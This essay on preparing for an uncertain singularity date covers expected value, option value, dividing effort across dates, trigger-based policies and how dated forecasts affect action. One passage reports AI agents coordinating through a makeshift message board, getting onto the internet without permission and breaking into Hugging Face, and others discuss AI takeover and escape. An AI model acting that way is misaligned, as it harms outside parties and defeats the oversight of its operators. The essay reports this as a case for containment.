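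The objection is stronger against small contributions. Suppose that cutting the loss by 1% means a one-in-100 chance of preventing it completely. The chance that Gina's program prevents the loss is then between one in 5,000 and one in 250, still above Buffon's threshold. If a thousand officials share the work equally, each has at most about one chance in 250,000 of preventing the loss, and by Buffon's threshold each could disregard that chance and quit. If they all did, there would be no program, so it makes more sense to apply the threshold to the program as a whole.

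The objection does succeed against anyone who really puts the chance of a singularity at one in a million. For them, the harmless measure would be worth taking only if the loss were above 100 million units, and they would be right to suspect an argument that depended on so large a loss.

### Other uses of the money

Gina compared preparing with doing nothing, but she could spend the unit on something else. If spending it on malaria nets would produce 3 units of benefit, the expected benefit of preparing has to exceed 3 units rather than 1, and the threshold rises from 10% to 30%. Thorstad has this sort of comparison in mind when he recommends working on poverty, disease and authoritarianism.

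One reply is that very few people work on most of these problems, and the first expert a government hires on a subject usually adds more than the hundredth. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of space law. Countries may soon agree on asteroid-mining rules that could last for decades, and only a small community of specialists would need to understand what an intelligence explosion might change.

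Preparation can also be useful even if no singularity comes. The resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor favor, such as testing the defenses of hospitals and power grids, also help against ordinary criminals. If a measure costs 1 unit and brings 0.9 units of benefit whether or not a singularity comes, the chance of a singularity has to justify only the remaining 0.1 units. The measure is then better than doing nothing at any probability above 1%, so anyone whose estimate falls in Gina's range can support it.

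These replies support a modest budget. As spending grows, the obvious measures are used up and each additional dollar does less, while money spent on malaria nets still saves lives. So uncertainty can justify some preparation for a singularity without making it a society's top priority.

### Not knowing what helps

Gina might accept everything so far and still not know which measures would make things better. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves distinguishes two ways this can happen. Helping someone across the road changes the timing of traffic and, through a long chain of events, could affect who is born a century later. But there is no more reason to expect those effects to be bad than good, so people can ignore them. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. Complex cluelessness arises when people have definite reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. For example, saving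 children from malaria may change the future size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad.

Preparing for a singularity looks like a case of complex cluelessness. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one way to slow the intelligence explosion, and so give institutions more time, is to start it earlier. If companies found more of the easy software improvements now, fewer would remain when AI took over the research, and AI would exhaust them sooner. Someone who accepts this argument could fund, as a safety measure, the same faster AI research that someone who rejects it would try to prevent. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that putting all advanced AI development in one project could reduce the pressure to cut corners but would concentrate power. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause, Patel replied that a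 pause could make an AI takeover more likely, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026).

In the worked example, suppose Gina thinks the chance that a measure helps could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, and that it otherwise does equal harm. Even if she were certain that a singularity was coming, the expected gain would range from −3 to +5, so better forecasts of the date wouldn't help her decide whether to adopt the measure.

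Cluelessness is a reason to choose measures that can go wrong in fewer ways, not to do nothing, since nobody knows the effects of doing nothing either. Teaching officials how AI works could conceivably do harm, for example by encouraging them to race against other countries, but the case against it is much weaker than the case against a pause or a single national project. Cluelessness also makes research into what works more valuable, provided it produces results before people have to act.

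### Preparing for the wrong thing

Plans can also fail because nobody knows what form the technology will take. Imagining the Digital Future's *Humans could fall so far behind future AIs or AI-augmented minds* (2026) recalls how badly physicists judged the atomic bomb. Ernest Rutherford thought atomic energy impossible in the same year that Leo Szilard saw how a chain reaction could work. Niels Bohr thought separating the isotopes would require turning a whole country into a factory. He was right about the scale of the effort but didn't foresee how quickly a country could do it. The essay recommends wide margins of error and what it calls adaptive capacity, which might mean officials who understand AI, have a legal right to companies' data, and can spend money without waiting for a new law.

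MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some preparation would be wasted. For example, if AI will soon search for drugs far better than people can, expanding the human search today helps only until then. They would start now on problems likely to arise before advanced AI can help, and on those where the chance to act will disappear.

Machine learning researchers can refuse to work for a reckless company, and the company has to care because it needs them. They lose most of that power once AI can do their jobs. Countries may lose a similar opportunity. The United States and China could promise now that whichever builds superintelligence first will share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. A guaranteed 20% of the benefits is worth more to most governments than a 20% chance of everything, but once one of them has won, it has little reason to sign. It may also have little reason to keep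 an earlier promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such a promise credible would be very hard. The researchers' case is a more convincing reason to prepare early, because it doesn't require anyone to keep a promise after gaining enormous power.

### Steps that nobody can take back

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied irreversible decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A developer can't make a valley wild again after building on it. If people expect to learn more about the valley's value, leaving it wild for now is therefore worth more than a simple comparison of expected values suggests, because they can still build later. Economists call this extra worth option value.

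Suppose an irreversible step has a 60% chance of gaining 10 units and a 40% chance of losing 10. Taking it now has an expected value of +2. If waiting a year loses 1 unit but reveals which outcome to expect, people can take the step only if it will succeed, and the expected value of waiting is 0.6 × 10 − 1, or +5. If they would learn nothing during the year, the expected value of waiting is only +1, and they should go ahead at once.

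This counts against rushing development, because people may be unable to switch off or retrain a superintelligence that escaped their control. It can also count against drastic restriction. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on huge investment and that a pause would frighten investors away, perhaps for good. He thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction. At a *New York Times* panel, after the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause, Max Hodak said that enforcing a ban on training AI would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). A government that had built one might keep it after the ban ended.

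Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little danger that stopping AI development would mean stopping it forever. She argues that people won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares refusing to stop to refusing to let someone put out the fire you are in because you might never get warm again. She also thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little.

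Grace is probably right about "forever", since the promise of profit would outlast any one government. But a pause could last much longer than its supporters intended. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and more than thirty years later the country still had no working reactor. Later generations of Italians can still choose to build one, but people might get no second try at superintelligence. The option-value argument is therefore stronger against building something nobody can control than against pausing, unless the pause requires powers that governments would keep.

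Careful design can make a pause easier to undo. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving proposes that one company stop its research on more capable AI and resume if its competitors don't follow. The company would move its researchers to safety work and products instead of firing them, so the team would still exist if the pause ended. This answers part of wolajacy's objection, though investors might leave anyway.

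Option value, the benefit of keeping choices open, is not a reason to delay inexpensive preparation. If a measure works only when taken early, waiting is the choice that can't be reversed. An organization can cancel a training program next year if the evidence changes, but it can't go back and train people for a crisis that has already started.

### Where Erdil and Kokotajlo part

On November 27, 2026, Patel published a conversation between Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. They agreed more than Patel had expected. Kokotajlo gives a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Erdil gives about 20%. They disagree mainly about whether better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips, could produce roughly ten years of progress in six months. Erdil said the evidence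 for that was too weak to justify high confidence, and gave it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years.

According to Patel, both think that the difference between their probabilities isn't huge and that either one is high enough for civilization to need a sensible plan. They also agree that the United States should stop antagonizing China if superintelligence is going to require a global treaty. This fits the worked example, where the harmless measure is worth taking at any probability above 10%.

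Kokotajlo's group favors pausing now, while Erdil considers a pause premature. Suppose a pause does 50 units of harm but reduces the loss of 1,000 units by 20%, or 200 units. The pause is worthwhile if the probability of facing that loss is above 25%. The expected net gain is +50 units at a probability of 50% and −10 at 20%, so two people who differ only in their probability estimates can reach opposite conclusions.

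Erdil and Kokotajlo also differ about the size of the loss. They disagree about how AIs that far outnumbered people would treat those people, and about how much it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice. If Erdil thought the loss would be half as large, the threshold for supporting a pause would be 50% instead of 25%. He could then move most of the way to Kokotajlo's probability and still oppose a pause.

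In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and was determined to race, the group would want development to resume as slowly as possible without letting China win. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He is replying to Dario Amodei, who considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the world would lose its benefits.

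80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Kokotajlo's preferred outcome, in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, each checks that the other complies, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Erdil's median year for full automation is also 2040, so Kokotajlo wants a treaty to produce a schedule close to the one Erdil expects anyway.

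## How to divide effort between early and late dates

Anyone preparing for a singularity has to decide which dates to prepare for. Planning only for the median year of a timeline is simple but works badly. Suppose an official's median is the end of 2036 and a safeguard takes four years to set up. If the official starts at the end of 2032, to finish just in time, there is an even chance that the singularity comes before the safeguard is ready. Under this plan, the official also has no reason to begin a fifteen-year project, even though there might be plenty of time for it if the singularity comes late.

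Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. In *Broad Timelines*, he warns officials against picking whichever year in such a range suits them. Officials who do this would be like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year but changes nothing because the experts also find it credible that it won't.

Early and late dates also call for different work. If transformative AI comes in 2028, the American president, the leading companies and the main methods will probably be the same as now. By 2035, Ord suggests, other companies may be ahead, China may have built up its own chip industry, and double-digit unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. Close ties to the people who run today's AI companies would be very useful if it comes in 2028, but perhaps not if it comes in 2035.

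### Which dates offer more leverage

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses "leverage" to mean the expected good a given effort would do if advanced AI arrived at a particular time. A date half as likely as another deserves equal attention if work aimed at it would do twice as much good.

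The main argument for putting effort into early dates is that nobody can do it later. People in 2040 will be able to prepare for a singularity in 2045, but only people working now can prepare for one in 2028. Less work will therefore be done before an early singularity. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) points out that if extra work brings diminishing returns, each additional researcher matters more for an early date. Early dates are also easier to plan for, because people already know which companies, methods and political leaders are likely to be involved.

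The case for directing effort at later dates is that slow investments have time to pay off. Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* describes several. People can learn skills that they will use for decades, or find out early that a field is heading in the wrong direction. They can also recruit others, and Ord thought an hour spent on this could produce a hundred hours of work later. In 2009 he and MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Some research also has to be done in sequence, so a larger team can't fully make up for a late start.

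Ord was more doubtful about doing specific research decades ahead, because it is hard to foresee what will matter. Someone could spend ten years making one kind of AI safe and then learn that a different kind mattered. He guessed that specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, while recruiting people or finding a better direction might be worth ten times as much in 2014 as later. He assumed that most of the danger from AI was 25 to 35 years away. If the date is 2030, the effects of recruiting have much less time to grow, and research on today's systems is less likely to address the wrong problem.

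Forethought compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. It argues that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the world would otherwise go well. By its rough estimates, a future without a takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable if automation came in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power. It would be 55% to 90% more valuable with automation in 2035 than in 2045, when authoritarian governments would probably have more influence over AI. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case is therefore worth as much as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

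Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately do better than that in the 2027 case, so they should concentrate on early dates. Donors probably should not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively until there has been time to start organizations and train staff. For problems other than AI takeover, such as coups carried out with AI, Forethought tentatively favors focusing on the 2045 case.

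The numbers are uncertain, and Forethought admits that the order could have been different if it had made the estimates on another day. The distinction between workers and donors is more reliable, because it depends mostly on how long hiring and training take.

### Working out the shares

Cotton-Barratt assumes that when people have very little idea how hard a problem is, each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of solving it. Going from 10 researchers to 20 would then help about as much as going from 100 to 200. With these logarithmic returns, the value of one more researcher is inversely proportional to the number already working.

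Suppose a period has probability p and leverage L, and receives a share x of all effort. A little more effort there adds a benefit proportional to

pL ÷ x

If this figure were higher for one period than for another, it would help to move some effort to the period with the higher figure. The figure is therefore equal for all periods in the best division, so each period's share of effort is proportional to its probability times its leverage.

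Take three periods: 2027–2030, 2031–2038, and everything after 2038. Give them probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and leverage of 1, 2 and 1. The products are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1.3, so the shares are 23%, 46% and 31%. With the same probabilities, other views about leverage give very different answers:

| Leverage of the three periods | 2027–2030 | 2031–2038 | After 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|
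| 1, 1, 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| 1, 2, 1 | 23% | 46% | 31% |
| 4, 2, 1 | 55% | 27% | 18% |
| 1, 2, 4 | 12% | 24% | 64% |

The share for the earliest period ranges from 12% to 55%, depending on the leverage assumed. Changing the probabilities has a smaller effect in this example, although people spend far more time arguing about dates than about leverage. If new evidence moved ten percentage points of probability from the last period to the first, the shares in the second row would become 31%, 46% and 23%.

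Estimates of leverage are also very rough. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to compare work on AI arriving within 20 years with work on AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. Their median estimates were that the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, that they could see what would be useful for it 1.5 times as well, and that the late problem would eventually receive 10 times as much work. Multiplying these makes extra work on the early case about 3.3 times as valuable as extra work on the late one, but the product ranges from 0.12 with all the lowest estimates to 153 with all the highest. A second model, in which work done today attracts more work later, made work on the late case about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one, even with median estimates.

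The formula already gives a neglected period extra weight because x is small. It is easy to count this advantage twice by also raising the period's leverage on the grounds that few people work on it. Leverage here should therefore cover only how much is at stake and how much the work can change.

The shares apply to everyone's combined effort, so one person doesn't have to match them. Suppose the right division is 23% for the earliest period, 46% for the middle and 31% for the latest, but the people already working on the problem are divided 60%, 25% and 15%. The latest period then has slightly less than half the effort it should have, the middle has slightly more than half, and the earliest has far too much, so a newcomer should work entirely on the latest period. Ord similarly recommends in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that individuals specialize while somebody covers each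 plausible date. He thinks governments do too little about early dates, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may do too little about late ones.

### Plans that work across many dates

If the shares depend heavily on numbers that nobody knows, it may be better to look for plans that don't need them. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes a method that uses computers to test plans against a very large number of possible futures instead of predicting which one will happen.

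Suppose a government plans to open an office in 2031 that would license automated AI research. Analysts could simulate the plan in thousands of futures with different automation dates, different speeds of progress after automation, and different degrees of cooperation from companies, then look for what the failures have in common. They might find that the plan works at almost any speed of progress if automation comes after 2031, and almost never if it comes before. The government could then pass the licensing law now, let an existing agency use the licensing powers in an emergency, and test the revised plan in the same way. People who disagree about the probability of automation before 2031 could still agree that the revision is an improvement, provided it adds little expense.

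The method still requires judgment. Analysts have to choose which futures to simulate, and leaving one out treats its probability as zero. If they included every disaster they could imagine, no affordable plan would do well in all of them. They also have to decide how much worse a plan may do in the likely futures in exchange for protection in the unlikely ones. Still, a list of failures is easier to argue about than whether the median date should be 2033 or 2038.

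### Acting on triggers

A plan can cover more possible dates if its expensive parts start only when certain evidence appears. Sarma and colleagues suggest choosing the evidence to suit the policy. Security measures should respond to what AI has been shown to do, since a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat even before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can respond to changes in jobs and wages, but governments need years to build the programs that deliver it.

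Their triggers for rethinking plans based on late dates include AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. By August 2026, AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's research work with only high-level supervision, so the second trigger may not be far away.

Sarma and colleagues nevertheless advise against making such triggers automatic. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were expected to stay difficult for years, but none of these achievements changed policy much on its own. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people argue about what they mean once AI reaches them. But if AI's abilities were doubling every few months, that argument could take up most of the time left to act. A reasonable compromise is for a measure to start unless a named official publishes, within,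 say, 30 days, reasons for stopping it.

A trigger also has to leave enough time for the measure it sets off. For example, the twelve-month inspection scheme discussed earlier would have to begin before AI took over all the research.

### What to start now

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. Their proposals have three aims: seeing how far companies have automated AI research, steering or limiting an intelligence explosion, and helping society adapt to one. Which proposals should come first depends on how long each takes to set up and what it would cost if no explosion came. The times and costs in this table are rough guesses:

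| Aim | Measure | Time to set up | Cost if nothing happens | When to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Standard company reports on automated research | about a year | low | now |
| Seeing | Auditors stationed inside companies | 1–2 years | moderate | train now, station on a trigger |
| Steering | Ways to verify an international agreement | several years | low | now |
| Steering | Procedures for pausing research in data centers | about a year | low unless used | prepare now, use on a trigger |
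| Steering | Limits on how fast AI's abilities may increase | 1–2 years | high | draft now, enforce on a trigger |
| Adapting | Emergency plans | months | low | now |
| Adapting | Legal safeguards on governments' own use of AI | several years | low | now |
| Adapting | Medical defenses against engineered diseases | several years | low, as they help in ordinary epidemics | now |

Slow, cheap measures should start first, because waiting saves little money and could make them useless. Medical defenses are a good example. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

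Expensive measures often have a slow stage that costs little. Parliament can spend two years debating a limit on AI's abilities without slowing any company down, because the large costs begin only when the limit is enforced. But creating the power to impose a limit could still do harm. Chan and colleagues warn that a government might use badly written rules to slow every company except one it favored. The law should therefore specify who can activate the limit, on what evidence, and when it expires.

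Reporting should also come early because most of the other triggers depend on it. A government that doesn't know how much research AI is doing inside companies can't tell when to send in the auditors or enforce a limit.

The event that should trigger some measures has arguably already happened. One such measure is testing automated research systems on isolated networks, which Chan and colleagues propose. In 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents, which were supposed to work separately on security tests, coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Better isolation would burden companies much less than a pause, and the evidence that they need it doesn't depend on any forecast of a singularity.

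### Careers and savings

Individuals face the same choice on a smaller scale. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect, and in March 2026 he gave transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. If the book would be worthless if AI arrived first, it keeps 80% of its expected value. A project with a probability q of coming too late must do 1/(1 − q) times as much good as a quick one to be equally worthwhile, which is 1.25 times as much when q is 20%, twice as much at 50%, and five times as much at 80%. A person who expects AI very soon should therefore give up many slow projects, but not one that would do ten times as much good. The formula leaves out any extra leverage that work has now, which would mean slow projects have to do even more good to be worthwhile.

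Fear of regret is a poor guide to dividing effort because people can regret preparing for either an early or a late date. Ord observes that people dread spending years on something that AI suddenly makes obsolete. Cotton-Barratt notes that people also hate the idea of spending twenty years preparing for an early date that passes without a singularity. Someone with either regret might still have made the right choice given what they knew.

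*Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) gives an example of how easily a career decision can change. Someone is considering a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027. It would make them 40% more effective each year through 2036 and make no difference after that. If they plan for a median date at the end of 2033, taking the degree and skipping it are equally good, because five years of work at 1.4 times the effect equal seven years of ordinary work.

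Now suppose that 15% of the important decisions about AI come before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036, and 40% later, which is roughly what Greenblatt expects. Up to 2036, going straight to work scores 15 + 45 = 60, and taking the degree scores slightly more, at 1.4 × 45 = 63. But if work before 2029 has three times as much leverage, going straight to work scores 90 and the degree still scores 63. The multiplier of three came from a survey about a slightly different question, and tlevin says it may be totally wrong, but any multiplier above 1.2 favors going straight to work.

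When a decision is this sensitive, it makes sense to prefer a choice that can be changed later. The applicant could ask the university to hold the place for a year. A student who has already started could take a leave of absence instead of dropping out, as tlevin has done.

Retirement saving raises the same issue, because some people who expect a singularity wonder whether a pension will be any use. A singularity could make savings pointless by making everything cheap or by causing a disaster. It could also make them more important, if AI took over most paid work and people had to live on what they owned. So even someone who is sure that a singularity will come by 2046 may still need savings.

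Suppose a worker saves $5,000 a year and earns 5% a year after inflation. After twenty years, they would have about $165,000. If they skipped the first five years, they would have only about $108,000 at the end. To catch up, they would have to save about $7,660 a year for the remaining fifteen years, or about 50% more. That is a substantial increase, but many people could manage it if the singularity did not arrive. Someone who had also withdrawn and spent an existing pension would have far more to replace, with fewer years of growth to help.

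## Whether dated forecasts motivate action or distort it

Forecasts of a singularity can change its date, because some of the people who read them run AI companies, fund research or write laws. A student who skips a degree because a singularity may come soon has no such effect. Many forecasters hope that naming a year will get people to prepare. Their critics worry that it will make people race, act carelessly or neglect the harm AI does already. Evidence could support or undermine either view, but so far there isn't much of it.

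### What a date might do

A date makes a claim testable. If someone predicts superintelligence "eventually", nothing that happens next year can count against them. Erdil and Kokotajlo ended their conversation with predictions for 2027. By Patel's summary, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game in Steam's large online store and control robots well enough to fold laundry about as fast as a person. Kokotajlo's prediction is the more useful test because Erdil's could come true whichever of them is right, since a superintelligence could also play games and fold laundry.

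Dates can also help people plan. An official who expects automated research around 2030 can work back from that year and see which laws to start drafting now. Without a date, slow and unglamorous work is easy to put off.

A dated forecast can also do harm. A company that thinks the decisive step is near may cut its safety tests to avoid falling behind. Officials may lose interest in present harms, and people may use the deadline as an excuse to skip safeguards. If the year passes uneventfully, people may stop listening to the forecaster, and perhaps to everyone else who works on the subject. Some forecasters may choose a date for the reaction it will get, whether or not they believe it.

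Each of these effects would leave traces:

| Possible effect | What would show it |
|---|---|
| People prepare sooner | A law, budget or research program that starts early and cites the forecast |
| Companies or countries race | Leaders cut safety work after they begin to expect an earlier date |
| Present harms lose attention | Concern, money or staff moves away from them |
| The deadline excuses haste | People drop a safeguard they wanted and give lack of time as the reason |
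| A missed date costs credibility | People trust the forecaster or the subject less after the year has passed |
| Someone picks a date for its effect | The public date differs from the private one, or stays equally far away as the years go by |

Even with such traces, it is hard to know what people would have done without the forecast. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people different messages, but they can test only small effects, such as changes in survey answers.

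### What the public does with a date

The most common complaint about talk of superintelligence is that it distracts people from biased decisions, deepfakes and lost jobs. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on public risk assessment, disputes that editorial. Its title suggests that the bigger the possible bang, the lower the bar for taking it seriously. This is a reason to discuss both kinds of risk, but it doesn't show that people can attend to both. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decisions, offers a more careful version of the complaint. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that long-term risks are serious but think extreme positions on superintelligence, hopeful or fearful, undermine the governance of AI.

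Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about either AI's threat to humanity's survival, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

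The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people rated as much more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

One result in the second experiment does suggest that existential headlines distract from present harms. People who had read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if all the hypotheses were false. After they corrected for this, the result just missed the threshold, with a p-value of 0.051. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily be due to chance.

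Reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about bias or lost jobs, at least for the few minutes an experiment lasts. But participants can rate both worries highly, and critics are mostly worried about newspapers and regulators, which have limited front-page space and staff to divide between the issues. Nobody has shown that talk of superintelligence takes money or staff from present problems, but these experiments don't rule it out.

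Unlike Hoes and Gilardi, who varied the subject of the headlines, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang varied the date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarizes their experiment, which randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth was a control group. An earlier date generally didn't make people more concerned about job losses, and it didn't make them more willing to support a universal basic income, limits on automation, or money for retraining. Together, the three messages made people slightly more worried about unemployment than the control group, but didn't change their policy preferences.

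This result is a problem for both sides, since a date that people ignore can't motivate them or make them panic. But the messages were about jobs, not a singularity, and some participants may not have believed that the losses would come by 2026. With roughly 600 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't see how the warnings relate to their own lives. In their test of messages on 1,063 people, concern rose more when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. Campaigners might therefore do better to write about the reader's own job than to move a forecast from 2040 to 2030.

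Ordinary voters, however, can do little with a date even if they believe it. A few thousand researchers, donors, executives and officials can act on one, but nobody has run such experiments on them. The evidence therefore has to come from particular cases, which are much harder to interpret.

### Yudkowsky's deadline

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set out to cause a singularity rather than predict one. His target for finishing an AI that could redesign itself was 2010, or preferably 2005. He explained that this was a deadline, not the most likely date. He expected someone to develop nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, and thought the resulting weapons might kill everyone unless a superintelligence arrived first to prevent it.

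He worked out the deadline by estimating when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate without special effort. He estimated 2010 for nanotechnology and 2020 for AI, so AI would arrive ten years too late. He thought people could close that gap, because AI research is comparatively easy to speed up with money and programmers. He expected copying human minds into computers to take until 2040 at the current rate, and he considered that gap hopeless to close.

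Yudkowsky then used the deadline to settle other questions. He wrote that he didn't think people could "afford to be picky, at all" about what kind of singularity they got. He argued that fighting over whether to upload a human or build an AI would delay both and make a nanotechnological war more likely, even though someone might suspect that the uploaded human would be kinder. He wanted supporters to oppose any attempt to regulate AI, and to evade the rules if they passed. If necessary, the project could move to Australia or China.

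The argument leaves out that a deadline is a reason to rush only if rushing doesn't make the result much worse. To take invented numbers, suppose that rushing gives a 70% chance of building a superintelligence before the weapons arrive, and working carefully gives 50%. If any superintelligence will do, people should rush. But suppose one built in a hurry has a 10% chance of turning out well, and one built carefully has a 50% chance. Rushing then gives a 7% chance of a good outcome and working carefully gives 25%, so people should work carefully even though the deadline is the same.

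The plan's one clear effect was that Yudkowsky and two supporters founded the nonprofit it called for, the Singularity Institute, in July 2000. Most of the rest was soon out of date. The plan had relied on volunteers writing open-source software and on a new AI industry, but by April 2001 the institute intended to build its AI with a small private team. The date probably helped the institute start quickly, but Yudkowsky was so committed to a singularity that he might well have founded the institute anyway.

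Yudkowsky changed his mind in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalls reviewing his "careful arguments" for going ahead at full speed and realizing that the AI he had proposed would have killed him. He decided that he should have refused to proceed until he knew it was safe. He mostly blames two things other than the deadline. He was afraid of losing status, because people in the field respected anyone who was ready to write code and had no respect for someone who said "I don't know how to do this yet." He also felt, without quite thinking it through, that the future couldn't really go wrong. So he might have been hasty even without the deadline, although it gave him an argument for haste.

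In the comments on that essay, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected that making AI safe would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI. A group that insisted on solving safety beforehand would therefore be unlikely to finish first or to affect the future. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could see what the problem required until they turned their back on their rivals and "the ticking clock". Legg was right that a group that comes last may have no influence, but if every group reasons this way, the safety problem will still be unsolved when the first one finishes.

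The year 2010 passed without nanotechnological weapons or self-improving AI. Yudkowsky's organization, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned from building AI to studying its dangers. The Spectator reports that he and Nate Soares, the institute's president, have since argued for an international treaty to stop all work that could lead to superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought time was short in 2000 and still thinks it may be. That belief made him want to act quickly both times, but he wanted to speed AI up when he expected it to be good and wants to stop it now that he doesn't.

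### Goertzel's ten years

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was more hopeful. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", a forecast that depended on people really trying. The magazine The New Atlantis (2009), in its coverage of his talk at that year's Singularity Summit, reports that he now gave himself seven years. Its blogger recalled the condition about really trying and added, "Darn." In *Happy Newtonmas fellow humans…* (2014), Goertzel announced a collection of his essays, mostly from 2008 to 2011, titled *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really Really Try*.

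No singularity came by 2016, but that doesn't refute Goertzel's claim, because he could fairly say that people hadn't tried hard enough. "If we really try" is closer to encouragement than to a testable forecast, because it doesn't specify how much effort counts as trying. Someone with $1 billion could test a forecast such as "With 200 researchers and $100 million a year, the chance is one half within ten years."

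The date of a singularity probably depends on effort, which can make forecasts hard to score. Suppose a project needs 100 units of work and researchers do 5 units a year, so it will take 20 years. A forecaster wrongly announces that it will take 10, donors respond by doubling the effort, and the researchers finish in 10. The forecast appears correct, although the project would have taken 20 years at the original pace. Similarly, if a forecast of disaster in 2030 persuades governments to slow AI down and no disaster occurs that year, the forecaster seems to have been wrong even though the warning served its purpose. Forecasters can avoid much of this confusion by stating what effort they assume, as the AI Futures Project does when it assumes that nobody deliberately slows development.

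Goertzel's date probably didn't bring the effort he wanted. Companies later spent enormous sums on AI, but most of the money went to large language models once those looked useful, not to the mixture of methods he favored. The blogger's "Darn" is a small example of the drawback of setting a date, because a reader who wasn't already sympathetic found the shrinking countdown funny.

If more effort brings a singularity closer, as Goertzel's slogan assumes, then less effort delays it. Kokotajlo's hope that a treaty will postpone superintelligence until 2040 depends on the same assumption.

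### *AI 2027* and its readers

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes an intelligence explosion month by month. An AI company automates its coding, then its research, and has a superintelligence within about a year. In one ending, the company and the American government keep racing against China, and AI whose goals have gone wrong kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, they slow down for a few months, switch to a safer method, and survive. The forecasters wrote that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they aimed for predictive accuracy. They invited readers to argue with it and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

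Lifland explained their motives more fully in episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Other people talked about an AI takeover without working out what it would look like, and he thought a concrete story would give them something to disagree with. The group also hoped to reach a wide audience, because a story feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. These motives are compatible, since someone can describe the future they honestly expect in the form that will affect readers most.

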